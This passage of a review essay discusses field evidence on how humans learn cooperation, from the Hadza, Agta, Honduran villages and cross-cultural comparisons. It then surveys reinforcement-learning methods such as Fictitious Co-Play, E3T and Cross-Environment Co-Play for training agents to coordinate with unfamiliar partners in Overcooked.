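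Even a score of 5 would not clearly favour the environment view, because the extra payoffs to cooperation would come from the Achuar's alliances, which depend on people continuing to honour them.

### Hadza who change camps

Hadza camps average only about 30 people, move every month or two, and often split or merge. Researchers can therefore study what happens to a person whose neighbours change, which comparing groups can't show. For *Hunter-Gatherers Maintain Assortativity in Cooperation despite High Levels of Residential Change*, Smith, Larroucau and colleagues visited 56 camps in 2010, 2013, 2014 and 2016 and ran a public goods game with 383 people, 137 of whom played in at least two of those years.

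Each player received four straws of honey and privately chose how many to put in a box. For every straw donated, the researcher added three more, then divided all the honey in the box equally among the adults who had played in that camp. With about ten players per camp, each donated straw gave the group four straws but returned only about 0.4 to the donor. On average, players donated 56 percent of their straws.

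Differences between camps accounted for 24 to 39 percent of the variance in contributions, depending on the year. Camps this small will differ somewhat by chance, but in every year the figure was higher than in at least 95 percent of simulations that shuffled players among the camps.

From one visit to the next, people kept only 22 percent of their campmates on average. In a fuller account of the study, Smith (2019), in *Hadza Hunter-Gatherers And The Evolution Of Human Cooperation*, tested whether people took their old level of giving with them. If $g_t$ is the number of straws a person gave on one visit, $g_{t-1}$ is what the same person gave on the previous visit and $\bar g_t$ is what the person's current campmates gave on average, the result was roughly

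$$g_t=\text{constant}+0.50\,\bar g_t-0.01\,g_{t-1}.$$

A player gave about half a straw more for each extra straw that campmates gave. What the player had given before made no detectable difference. After Smith controlled for age, sex, marriage, number of children and closeness to a market, the increase fell to 0.36 of a straw but remained statistically significant.

People seem to have changed their giving to match their camp, rather than choosing camps that matched their giving. Pairs who gave similar amounts in one year were no more likely than other pairs to share a camp at the next visit, and generous people didn't keep more of their campmates than others did.

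It is less certain that they learned it from their campmates. People in a camp also share the same weather, hunting luck and income from tourists. If a good week made everyone generous, their gifts would match even if they hadn't influenced each other. In 2013, 76 players also chose how many straws of honey to gamble on an even chance of doubling them, and willingness to gamble clustered by camp too. Shared conditions are a more likely explanation for this than each camp having its own gambling norm, so it is a serious possibility that they also explain the matching gifts. Contributions still clustered after Smith controlled for gambling, but only slightly more than chance would readily produce.

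In the study, Hadza people apparently didn't carry a cooperative disposition from camp to camp, as we would expect them to if they had one. Smith also asked 94 people to rank their campmates' character. They disagreed about who was generous or honest, but agreed more about who worked hard and who hunted well. We would expect the disagreement about generosity if nobody in the camp were reliably more generous than anyone else. Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers* describes another experiment, in which Hadza rarely shared equally when they could keep more.

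However, a single choice between zero and four straws is a crude measure of character, and with a standard error of 0.09, a modest correlation between a person's choices at one visit and the next is still possible. Laboratory studies of Western participants have found small to medium correlations in how cooperatively the same person plays over time. Those participants usually play with anonymous strangers each time, while the Hadza played with people they knew, and with different people at each visit.

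### The same game in 134 villages

One experiment shows more directly how partners can influence one another when the incentives stay the same. In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025) had 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages play ten rounds of a public goods game in fixed, anonymous groups of five. Players earned between $3.75 and $11.09 in a region where a typical income is about $2 a day.

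Contributions soon split into a high path and a low path, which rarely converged again. When about 60 percent of players gave more than average in the first few rounds, cooperation was very likely to end high. Players moved from the high path to the low one more often than the reverse. Everyone played the same game, so this resembles the theory that one environment can have several stable norms.

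People on the same path might have been similar from the start. To separate influence from similarity, Papamichalis and colleagues compared each player's contributions across rounds, allowed for anything that affected a whole village in a given round, and used the other members' older contributions to predict their more recent ones. They estimate that when the others gave one unit more in one round, a player gave almost one unit more in the next. What the others gave in the same round, which players couldn't see, had almost no effect. The estimate assumes that older contributions affect a player only through the most recent round, which may be wrong if people hold grudges for longer.

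This is strong evidence that partners affect what people do, but weaker evidence that they affect people's dispositions, because even selfish players have reason to respond to one another in a repeated game. Once the analysis accounted for players' measured characteristics, most of the remaining variation was between individuals and little was between villages. So people from different villages don't seem to have brought very different norms to this game, even though the groups playing it came to behave differently.

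People in the Honduras and Hadza studies adjusted to the group they were in, but neither study provides evidence that meeting many different partners makes people more cooperative. Cooperation may even suffer when groups keep changing. *Human cooperation in changing groups in a large-scale public goods game* (Otten, Frey and colleagues, 2022) analysed 1.5 million decisions by about 135,000 online players and found that changes in a group's membership were associated with lower cooperation. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* (Smith, Dyble and colleagues, 2016) studied the Agta, hunter-gatherers in the Philippines, and found more reciprocal sharing in camps with stable membership.

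Both findings are correlations, and people have selfish reasons to share with someone who will be there to return the favour. Still, they fit the evidence from Brazil's sea fishermen, who worked in steady crews. The evidence that people learn cooperation from others mostly points to the influence of a consistent group rather than a variety of partners.

### What children pick up

If people learn norms while growing up, children should resemble the adults around them. In *Cooperation and partner choice among Agta hunter-gatherer children*, researchers gave five sweets to each of 179 children aged 3 to 18 and asked whether they wanted to keep each one or give it to someone else. The only strong predictor of how much children shared was the average cooperativeness of the adults in their camp. Age, sex, relatedness and the cooperativeness of the children's own parents were not strongly associated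 with sharing.

Inherited generosity or teaching at home probably doesn't explain much of the pattern, because the link with parents is weak. Children seem to take after the whole camp. But adults and children in a camp also live through the same shortages and good seasons, so the Agta result has the same weakness as the Hadza result.

Experiments can rule out shared circumstances as an explanation, because the researcher decides what each child sees. In studies from the 1960s and 1970s that Henrich and colleagues review, children watched someone either give up something valuable or act selfishly, and readily imitated what they saw. The effect was sometimes still present months later, and it sometimes carried over to quite different situations. Children also judged and punished others by the standards they had learned. Because the effects can last and extend beyond the original task, these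 studies are the best evidence in the human literature that people can acquire something like a disposition from exposure to others.

House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020) connected this kind of learning to differences between societies in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*. In eight societies, adults' choices about whether to be generous matched what others in their society judged to be right. Children across these societies became more responsive to newly introduced norms in middle childhood, when their behaviour also began to differ between societies. Children who develop a similar responsiveness to norms can therefore come to behave differently because their local norms differ.

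Age may also explain part of the contrast with the Hadza. In the United States, young schoolchildren are rather selfish in these games. People become fairer until about age 20 and change little after that. Adults whose general outlook has settled could still adjust how much honey they give to fit the camp they live in.

### How much groups differ

The importance of local learning also depends on how much behaviour varies between groups. In *Demography and ecology drive variation in cooperation across human populations*, Lamba and Mace (2011) studied villages of the Pahari Korwa, a people in India, using a public goods game played for money and another game involving salt. They argued that these villages differed from each other about as much as the earlier field studies had found whole societies to differ. If so, differences that looked cultural might come from local conditions, such as a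 village's size and make-up.

In *Culture does account for variation in game behaviour*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2012) reply that differences between villages accounted for 4 percent of the variance in money contributions in Lamba and Mace's study, while differences between societies accounted for 12 percent of the variance in ultimatum offers in the first field project. Henrich and colleagues also divided the variance in their second round of fieldwork, which included the third-party game where an onlooker can punish, into two parts.

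| Measure | Variance between societies | Variance between communities within a society |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator offers | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| Ultimatum offers | 23.5% | 3.0% |
| Third-party game offers | 10% | 4.3% |
| Lowest ultimatum offer accepted | 29.5% | 1.8% |
| Lowest offer an onlooker left unpunished | 37.9% | 2.8% |

On every measure, societies differed from each other much more than communities within the same society did. This contradicts the claim that the two kinds of variation are about equal, but it doesn't show that people learned the differences from one another, because societies also differ in their livelihoods, markets and many other respects.

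The reply by Henrich and colleagues contains figures that partly support Lamba and Mace. Among the Tsimane, differences between villages accounted for 13 percent of the variance in ultimatum offers and 27 percent in public goods contributions. They cite this to show that public goods games tend to exaggerate differences between villages. But it also means that, at least in this small sample, villages of one people can differ as much as the fifteen societies did in the first project.

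Lamba and Mace's own explanation is not very secure. In the money game, contributions varied with a player's age and with how many people the player would invite to a festival. In the salt game, the predictors were a player's number of adult sisters and the size of the village. The field team objects that Lamba and Mace tried dozens of variables, so a few could have correlated with players' behavior by chance. The team also objects that it is unclear why sisters should matter for salt but not for money.

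A much broader comparison seemed to favour transmission. In *Behavioural variation in 172 small-scale societies* (2015), the anthropologists Sarah Mathew and Charles Perreault studied records of Native American societies in western North America. They tried to predict whether a society had each of 457 traits, using its local ecology and its cultural history. They measured cultural history by how closely the societies' languages were related and how near the societies were to one another. Cultural history had a larger combined effect than ecology for 70 percent of the traits.

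Mary Towner, Mark Grote and Monique Borgerhoff Mulder reconstructed the analysis and found that this figure means little on its own. Mathew and Perreault had added up the effect sizes in each category, but 11 of their 17 predictors measured history and only 6 measured ecology. If neither mattered and each model ended up with one predictor picked at random, that predictor would still measure history 65 percent of the time. Towner and her colleagues also found that 24 of the 457 models had failed to reach a stable solution. Mathew and Perreault respond in *Cultural history, not ecological environment, is the main determinant of human behaviour* (2016) that their results are robust.

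Even if they are right, the study is only indirect evidence about cooperation. ASU News' *How we were raised, not physical environment, explains human behavior* lists technology, marriage, kinship and ceremonies among the traits. People may learn from their ancestors how to make baskets or hold weddings and still decide how much to share based on what they gain from sharing.

*Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation* (Spadaro, Graf and colleagues, 2022), the largest comparison of cooperation itself, combined 1,506 studies of social dilemmas from 70 societies. It found that cooperation with strangers varied very little between societies after controlling for how each study was run. Grouping the societies by culture explained none of the variation, and none of the factors tested, including religion and the rule of law, predicted it.

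This result is hard to reconcile with the view that national cultures differ greatly in how willing people are to cooperate with strangers. It conflicts less with the small-scale findings, because the samples and games are so different. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis took place in large, market-based societies, often with university students, whose ultimatum offers also differ little between countries. The lives of Machiguenga farmers and Lamalera whalers differ much more than those of students in different countries. The small-scale studies also relied mainly on the ultimatum game, where norms about fair offers and rejection matter more than they do in a typical social dilemma.

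The similarity among students in different countries doesn't favour either view of where cooperation comes from. These students face similar incentives, but they also grow up with similar schools and media and are used to dealing with strangers.

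## Training one agent with many partners

Jha and colleagues showed that an agent can learn to coordinate with strangers by practising with a copy of itself in many kitchens. Earlier research had mostly tried varying the partners instead, because agents trained by self-play in a single kitchen did badly with people.

### Why self-play agents did badly with people

By 2019, self-play had produced agents that could compete with human experts at Go and StarCraft. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Micah Carroll and colleagues argued that this success would not carry over to teamwork. Their examples involve an agent that always expects the other player to choose the best move. In a competitive game, the agent expects 3 points but gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In a common-payoff game, it expects 8 points but gets 1 when its partner makes a mistake.

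To test this, the researchers recorded people playing Overcooked in pairs, about 16 games per kitchen, and trained models to imitate them. They used one model as a training partner and kept another, built from different games, to stand in for people in tests. Self-play agents scored very well with their own copies but much worse with the stand-in. Agents that had trained with the first model did far better with the stand-in, even though their training partner was a crude imitation of a person.

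Sixty people then played, each with one type of agent. The agents trained with the human model beat the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly matched them in the other two. Their advantage was smaller than in the simulated tests, perhaps because people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them. In Asymmetric Advantages, for example, self-play agents used only one of the two pots. When a person started filling the other pot, the agent waited for the person to deliver soup from the first. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents kept colliding with people until the person gave way.

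Carroll and colleagues concluded that agents should learn about people. They also considered another explanation: an erratic partner, whether or not it resembles a person, takes the agent into more unfamiliar situations. They thought this unlikely but suggested training one agent on many layouts to see whether self-play would then work, much as CEC later did.

### Fictitious Co-Play

Recording people is expensive, so Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried to get the same benefit from artificial partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, works as follows:

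1. Train 32 agents by self-play for a billion steps each, changing only the random seed, so that they can settle on different conventions.
2. Keep three saved versions of each agent: one from before any training, one that earns about half the final reward, and the finished agent.
3. Freeze all 96 versions so that they stop learning.
4. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from this pool.

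Agents that learn together in a common-payoff game tend to converge on one way of playing, so even a large group may offer little variety. If the partners are frozen, so that they stop learning, the new agent has to do all the adapting. For example, it has to work around a partner that always walks clockwise.

The early versions require no extra training because every agent passes through them as it becomes skilled. They mattered a great deal. Strouse and colleagues removed them from the pool and counted the soups delivered in 540-step games, averaged over five kitchens.

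| Test partner | Full pool | Finished agents only | Finished agents with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| New self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The number of self-play runs mattered less. An agent trained with the finished agents and early versions from just four runs, 12 partners in all, made 8.4 soups with the model of human play, compared with 4.7 for an agent trained with 32 finished agents. Adding runs helped up to about 32.

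A likely reason is that skilled partners rarely leave a job half done or stand in the way, so an agent that has met only such partners gets little practice at finishing jobs that others abandon. Strouse and colleagues also found that people stand still for most of a game, which self-play agents seldom see in training.

The researchers then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soup on average than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a group that had learned together, or an agent trained with a model of human play (p < 0.001 for each). People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of the others, although the preference over the agent trained with the human model was only just significant (p = 0.047).

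This is good evidence that artificial partners can prepare an agent for real people. It is weaker evidence that they work better than human data, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only about a third as much human play per kitchen as Carroll and colleagues had. A model of people trained on more play might have been a better training partner.

The result also concerns only cooperative skill. Strouse and colleagues warn that their method doesn't guarantee that an agent will act in its partner's interests, or that what the partner wants is harmless.

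### Adding noise instead of partners

E3T, the method that scored highest with people in Jha and colleagues' study, avoids the cost of training a pool. As *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) describes it, E3T builds the partner by mixing the agent's own policy with a random one, and the agent learns to predict the partner's actions at the same time. If the random policy chooses equally among Overcooked's six actions, the partner takes action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability

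$$\rho(a\mid s)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\frac{\varepsilon}{6},$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\varepsilon$ is the share of random behaviour. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.3 and the agent itself would certainly step left. Its partner then steps left 75 percent of the time and takes each of the other actions 5 percent of the time.

The noise gives the agent practice with a partner who makes mistakes, and the prediction task gives it a reason to watch what the partner does. But random mistakes don't make the partner follow a different plan. If the agent would always go left, the chance that its noisy partner goes right ten times in a row is about one in ten trillion. E3T therefore provides partners who make mistakes more readily than partners who follow other conventions.

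Including unskilled partners may be the more useful way to add variety when training an agent to work with people, since Fictitious Co-Play did much worse without such partners. Kang and colleagues' method, which also did well with people, exposes an agent to many imperfect partners too.

### Better partners and agents that recognise them

A fixed pool of partners includes only the habits its training runs happened to produce. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) instead draws partners from a generative model, a program that can produce new examples of what it has learned. An adversary searches this model for partners the agent handles badly, and the agent then trains with them.

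In the cooking game Overcooked, an unconstrained adversary could choose a partner that sabotages every soup, which would teach the agent little about cooperation. The generative model prevents this because it can only simulate partners that cooperate. This method significantly improved the agent's performance in live games with people.

Another way to make partners more realistic is to give them human limitations. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, used a game where two players land a spacecraft, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. They trained 45 partners that react after a delay averaging 140 to 190 milliseconds, need time to recover between actions and miss small changes in speed and tilt. The exact limits vary by partner.

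When 20 beginners and the simulated partners each played alone, the constrained partners behaved more like the beginners than unconstrained agents did. Their statistical distance from the human group was 4.12, compared with 7.41 for the unconstrained agents. Two random halves of the human group were typically only 1.19 apart, so the constrained partners are still a rough imitation of people.

These partners also differed from one another much more than those in other pools. The standard deviation of agents' average scores across constrained partners was more than 100 points, compared with 7 to 29 points in the other pools. Yet agents trained with them did only about as well as Fictitious Co-Play agents when paired with partners that neither training method had produced. Simmons and colleagues plan to test their agents with 100 people, which will show whether training with partners that have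 human-like limits helps agents work with actual humans.

Other researchers have concentrated on how the agent responds to its partners. *PECAN* (2023) added a component that estimates a partner's level, so the agent can treat partners differently. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) goes further with an agent that infers which strategy its partner is using. That agent outscored E3T, which beat the remaining methods, including PACE. PACE rewards an agent for actions that help it identify its partner, but it did about as well as ordinary training with a pool of partners because the agent couldn't identify its partner quickly enough for the information to be useful.

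It is often unclear how much these agents learn about a partner. Zhang and colleagues found that predicting the next state of the game helped their agent coordinate, but the agent learned more about a partner's general skill than about what that partner would do next.

*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska et al., 2026) describes an agent that trains without partners. The agent keeps a list of things its partner may or may not be able to do, such as lifting a heavy object. After each task, it simulates how the task would have gone under different versions of the list and favours the versions whose simulated outcomes best match what happened. It can then use the list to plan a different task with the same partner.

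In 225 recorded games of Overcooked, the 15 players often departed from the plan the program rated best. The program's estimates improved when it compared each game with several reasonable plans. Because the games were recordings, they don't show whether people would have scored higher with the agent. Still, the method suggests that designers can build in some ability to adapt, so an agent doesn't have to learn all of it from varied partners.

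### When more variety made coordination worse

If an agent needs varied partners, the most varied pool should produce the best agent. Saeed Hedayatian, Varun Bhatt and colleagues tested this in a paper in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). They used quality-diversity search, which looks for the highest-scoring team of each type instead of the highest-scoring team overall. They sorted teams into 1,000 possible types by how many onions and dishes one cook picked up and how many ingredients it put in the pot.

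Hedayatian and colleagues compared the resulting pool with pools made by four existing methods: Fictitious Co-Play; MEP, which rewards partners for choosing actions that are unusual in the pool; TrajeDi, which rewards them for playing out the game differently; and HSP, which gives them random preferences among tasks such as fetching onions. They trained agents with each pool and tested them in six kitchens with partners they had not trained with.

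| Pool | Variety of tasks done | Variety of skill | Loss when partners switch | Score with new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-diversity search | 10.34 | 4.77 | −8.55 | 0.24 |
| HSP | 8.61 | 14.32 | 32.81 | 0.51 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 7.46 | 16.36 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| TrajeDi | 7.24 | 16.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| MEP | 6.65 | 16.97 | 9.82 | 0.47 |

The new pool had the widest variety of tasks but by far the least variety of skill, and it produced the worst coordination. The search kept only the best team of each type and started from an agent that could already cook. The pool may therefore have had the same flaw as a Fictitious Co-Play pool without early versions, which lacks partners who play badly.

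Skill can't be the whole explanation, though. Among the other four pools, HSP scored highest despite having the least variety of skill. A pool may need some weak partners but stop benefiting as more are added.

Hedayatian and colleagues favour another explanation, that a good pool teaches an agent to form expectations about its partner. To measure this, they replaced the partner halfway through a game. An agent that has adjusted to its first partner should do worse after the switch, while one that ignores its partner should hardly be affected. Agents from the quality-diversity pool did no worse, which suggests that they played much the same way with everyone.

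Across the five pools, the loss from switching had a rank correlation of 0.7 with the score, compared with −0.4 for variety of tasks and 0.3 for variety of skill. But a random ordering of five pools would produce a correlation of at least 0.7 about 12 percent of the time, and without the quality-diversity pool the correlation falls to 0.4. The loss could also come from the new partner, which takes over a kitchen that someone else has arranged and may itself play badly from there.

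HSP's high score also needs some caution, because the test partners came from a method much like HSP's own, so the HSP agent had practised with the most similar partners. This advantage doesn't explain why the quality-diversity agents did so much worse than the other three, which didn't have it. The study is therefore good evidence that more variety doesn't guarantee better coordination, but it offers only suggestive evidence about what does.

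*PopGen* (2026) reports that more varied partner pools raised scores with new partners, although the gains levelled off beyond a pool of four. The agent served the soup when its partner fetched onions, and fetched onions when its partner took the dish. This suggests that variety helps when different partners call for different responses. Two partners who pick up different numbers of onions may look different in a count of tasks but require much the same behaviour from the agent.

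In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) build a pool of teams and reward the members not only for playing differently but also for actions that lead teammates to follow up, such as passing on an ingredient. They then train a program to identify which team in the pool a game resembles, and give the new agent a bonus for moving the game towards the style of the higher-scoring teams.

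In tests, ten people played one-on-one with this agent, and twenty played in pairs with it as a third cook. It significantly outscored both rival agents, MEP and a method that generates partners, in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. The gains came where the team had to complete a long series of steps before earning anything. In such a task, even a wide variety of partners may not help if few of them ever finish the soup.

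### Whether Overcooked requires adapting to a partner

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Overcooked, so it matters what a high score there requires. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem in *OvercookedV2* with a guessing game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, and Bob has to name the animal. Every button lights a numbered bulb, and the number is even for one animal and odd for the other, so Bob can always answer correctly without learning Alice's habits. Self-play agents still fail with new partners because they have seen only the bulbs their own Alice usually lights, while a Bob trained with an Alice who presses buttons at random succeeds with everyone.

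Gessler and colleagues suspected that Overcooked agents fail for the same reason. They trained ten agents by self-play, periodically paired them with one another and saved situations from those games. Each agent still trained only with its own copy, but now started from the saved situations. The table shows how many points agents lost when they played with strangers instead of their own copies.

| Kitchen | Loss after ordinary self-play | Loss after practice from saved situations |
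|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0 | 1 |
| Forced Coordination | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 104 | 44 |
| Coordination Ring | 118 | 71 |

In the Overcooked kitchens Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, ordinary self-play agents already did about as well with strangers as with their training partners, so those kitchens are of little use for measuring how well a method prepares agents for new partners. In Forced Coordination, practising from unfamiliar situations removed most of the loss in performance with strangers. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is difficult largely because of unfamiliar situations and is not a suitable test of coordination with strangers.

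That conclusion is too strong for the last two kitchens. Agents still lost about a quarter of their score in both. These are the kitchens where cooks can circulate in either direction, so conflicting conventions are a natural explanation for at least part of the loss. The saved situations also came from games among the same ten agents that later met in the tests, so the agents had practised in the situations their test partners create, though not with the partners themselves.

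Varied partners and varied kitchens both put an agent in situations its own habits would have avoided. Fictitious Co-Play's unskilled partners, E3T's random actions and CEC's random layouts may all help partly for this reason, which makes it harder to separate the partner view from the environment view. A high score in the old kitchens therefore doesn't show that an agent has learned to read its partner.

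Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens that require more than that. Cooks see only their surroundings, and in some kitchens only one cook can see which recipe to make. The other has to work it out from its partner's behaviour, from a button that reveals the recipe but carries a penalty, or from whether earlier dishes were accepted. Agents trained by self-play invented signals, such as putting a particular ingredient on a counter, that unfamiliar partners couldn't interpret.

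Practice from saved situations no longer solved the problem. In four of the six new kitchens, agents trained that way averaged negative scores with strangers, because wrong deliveries lost points. Fictitious Co-Play did best in those four but averaged only 6 to 46 points, while self-play agents scored 145 to 194 with copies of themselves. In the other two kitchens, where a cook can show the recipe by starting to make it, Fictitious Co-Play did worst.

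The pool of partners in these tests was fairly small, and a larger one might have helped. Even so, frozen partners with fixed private codes are poorly suited to training an agent for this task. Varied partners can show the agent that codes differ, but they give it no practice at agreeing on a new one, because their own codes never change.

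## Studies that vary both environments and partners

Training in varied kitchen environments or with varied partners can help an agent work with unfamiliar partners, but a study that varies only one can't show whether the agent also needs the other. Several studies have varied both, though not always for the same agent.

### Four games, one change at a time

McKee and colleagues used four games. In HarvestPatch, six players share an orchard. In their version of Overcooked, players cook tomato soup. In Traffic Navigation, eight players cross a grid to reach their own goals and lose a point whenever they collide. In Capture the Flag, two teams of two try to steal each other's flag.

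In the experiments on environment variety, agents trained on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 generated layouts, always with copies of themselves, and were tested on 100 new layouts. In the experiments on partner variety, agents trained on a single layout in populations of one, two, four or eight, with populations of 16 added in Capture the Flag. These agents were then tested on the same layout with members of other populations.

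| Game | New layouts, after training on 1 | New layouts, after training on 10,000 | Familiar layout, population of 1 | Familiar layout, population of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | 96.9 | 112.5 | 191.6 | 184.2 |
| Traffic Navigation | 6.3 | 58.9 | 56.8 | 58.8 |
| Overcooked | 0.4 | 274.0 | 199.5 | 302.9 |
| Capture the Flag | 3.0 | 150.5 | 751 (rating) | 1,123 (rating) |

The ratings in the last row use the Elo system from chess, so they are not comparable with the scores.

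Training on more layouts raised scores on new layouts in all four games, but the number of layouts agents needed depended on the game. In Traffic Navigation, agents trained on ten layouts scored 28.4, about half of what agents eventually reached. In Overcooked, agents scored 2.8 after training on ten kitchens and 103 after training on 100. A designer who builds ten kitchens by hand may therefore wrongly conclude that varying them doesn't work.

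The gap between scores on familiar and new layouts also shrank significantly in every game, with p < 0.00001 in three of them and weaker evidence in HarvestPatch (F(4,45) = 4.8, p = 0.0025). In HarvestPatch, most of the change came from lower scores on familiar layouts. Agents trained on one orchard averaged 152 in it, but with a standard deviation of 75, since some orchards have far more apples than others. If the ten orchards used for this condition happened to have many apples, the gap would look large whatever the agents had learned. Scores on new layouts avoid this problem. A rough analysis of variance on their published means and standard deviations gives F(4,45) = 2.3 and a p-value of about 0.07, so the benefit in HarvestPatch is likely but not firmly established.

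Training on more layouts sometimes made agents worse on familiar ones. In Capture the Flag, teams trained on 100 layouts had the highest rating on a familiar layout, at 1,245, while teams trained on 10,000 had 1,124.

Partner variety helped in only two of the games. In Overcooked, scores rose by about half as the population grew from one agent to eight (F(3,76) = 5.2, p = 0.0077), with the largest increase from one agent to two. In Capture the Flag, the rating rose from 751 for a single agent to 1,145 for a population of 16. Population size had no detectable effect in HarvestPatch (F(3,16) = 0.06, p = 1.0) or Traffic Navigation (F(3,16) = 0.22, p = 1.0).

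One reason for the result in Traffic Navigation may be that the partners hardly differed. McKee and colleagues measured how often two members of a population would choose different actions in the same situation. For populations of eight, the rate was 0.54 in Overcooked but only 0.18 in Traffic Navigation, where most players probably take the shortest safe route. Similarity between partners can't explain the result in HarvestPatch, where the rate was 0.49. Perhaps the HarvestPatch agents differed in ways their partners didn't need to respond to, such as which patch they visited first.

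The number of training runs also matters. Each population size had twenty runs in Overcooked but only five in HarvestPatch and Traffic Navigation. The spread between runs suggests that five runs would have revealed a gain as large as the one in Overcooked in either game, but could have missed a gain of about a fifth.

These experiments don't show whether the two kinds of variety work better together. Write $S_{11}$ for the score of an agent trained with many layouts and many partners, $S_{10}$ for many layouts and one partner, $S_{01}$ for one layout and many partners, and $S_{00}$ for one of each. The interaction is

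$$I=(S_{11}-S_{10})-(S_{01}-S_{00}).$$

The first bracket measures how much varied partners add for an agent that has seen many layouts, and the second measures the same for an agent that has seen only one. If $I$ is positive, each kind of variety makes the other more useful. McKee and colleagues always held one factor at its minimum while changing the other, so they have no score for $S_{11}$.

They did train some HarvestPatch populations of four on 1,000 layouts, but only to measure how differently the agents behaved from one another. The difference was 0.30, compared with 0.36 for populations of four trained on one layout. The comparison is rough because the two measurements come from different situations. Still, it raises the possibility that training partners on many layouts makes them more alike, which would be a problem for a designer who wants variety in both layouts and partners.

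### Training with both at once

Zhang and colleagues trained agents with both varied partners and varied kitchens. They report that Jha and colleagues had already tried this and couldn't get good results with standard networks. A likely difficulty is that when both change from game to game, an agent that delivers few soups can't easily tell whether the kitchen or the partner is the cause.

Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, has two stages:

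1. Train several partner agents separately, each by self-play across many generated kitchens. Keep early, middle and late versions of each, as in Fictitious Co-Play, and freeze them.
2. Train a new agent, the cooperator, with partners drawn from this pool, again across many generated kitchens.

The cooperator also has to predict what will happen next. Its network condenses the game so far into a list of numbers, $z_t$. From $z_t$ and the agent's own action $a_t$, a second part of the network predicts the next state of the game, $s_{t+1}$. Training maximises

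$$J_{\text{both}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(s_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the state that actually followed and $\lambda$ sets how much prediction counts. The next state depends on the partner's action as well as on the kitchen, so a network can't predict it well without keeping some information about the partner. Prediction also gives the network feedback at every step, whereas a soup arrives only occasionally.

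Zhang and colleagues first tested the method in a foraging task, where two agents earn a reward by standing on the same one of two goals. They reserved some goal positions and partners for testing. Every method did well with familiar partners and goal positions. Agents trained with the goals in one place failed when the goals moved, whether they had practised with copies of themselves or with a pool of partners. Agents trained by self-play on many goal positions handled new positions well with a familiar partner, but when both the partner and the positions were new, they earned about half as much as Cross-Environment Co-Play agents.

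Half is roughly the result we would expect if each agent followed its own fixed rule, such as taking the more northerly goal, because two arbitrary rules would agree about half the time. It is unclear why self-play on many layouts did so much better with strangers in Jha and colleagues' two-square game, which looks very similar except that the agents had to choose different squares.

In the foraging task, training with a pool of partners appears to help more when the environments also vary. It did little for agents trained in one environment, because they failed as soon as the goals moved, but agents trained in many environments earned about twice as much with a pool of partners as with self-play. Some of that gain may be due to the prediction task, which the self-play agents didn't have.

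The results in Overcooked support the same conclusion. Agents trained with Cross-Environment Co-Play had the best average score with unfamiliar partners in the five classic kitchens, although they had never practised there and most of the agents they were compared with had. They also beat agents trained by self-play across many kitchens when tested on 100 new layouts. However, these layouts came from the same generator that Jha and colleagues wrote, so their walls followed the five classic floor plans.

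Zhang and colleagues then recruited 73 people online and assigned each to Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Everyone played one 200-step game with each of six types of agent, in random order. Cross-Environment Co-Play scored significantly higher than the other five, and people rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. This is the best evidence so far that varying both kitchens and partners in training helps agents cooperate with people, because those five included both self-play across many kitchens and several kinds of partner pool. But E3T, which had beaten self-play across many kitchens in the earlier study with 80 people, was not among the six.

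When the researchers removed the prediction task, scores with unfamiliar agents fell clearly, but this doesn't show how much prediction and exposure to partners each contributed. Training a self-play agent on many kitchens with the same prediction task would help separate the two effects.

On a measure of how much partners' choices differ in the same situation, the partner pool scored 0.30, about the same as a Fictitious Co-Play pool at 0.31. A pool made with CoMeDi, a method designed to produce partners with incompatible habits, scored 0.43, but agents trained with it did worse with people. As with the quality-diversity pool, the most varied partners didn't produce the best agent.

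There is also some direct evidence that the cooperator adapts to its partner. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it holds an onion while the nearest pot contains one onion and a pot farther up contains two. With a skilled partner, it usually puts the onion in the nearest pot, which is efficient if the partner will bring another. With an unskilled partner, it more often walks to the other pot and completes that soup itself. Across the five classic kitchens, the cooperator's choices in matching situations depended on its partner's skill more than chance would explain (p < 0.001).

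### What varied partners add in varied kitchens

Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, had already successfully varied both environments and partners, so Zhang and colleagues' statement that nobody had done this before is too strong. Ruhdorfer and colleagues use no pool of partners. They make each partner by mixing the agent's own policy with random actions, as E3T does, but the share of random actions varies from none to all. Some partners also have a lasting preference for certain actions, such as moving left.

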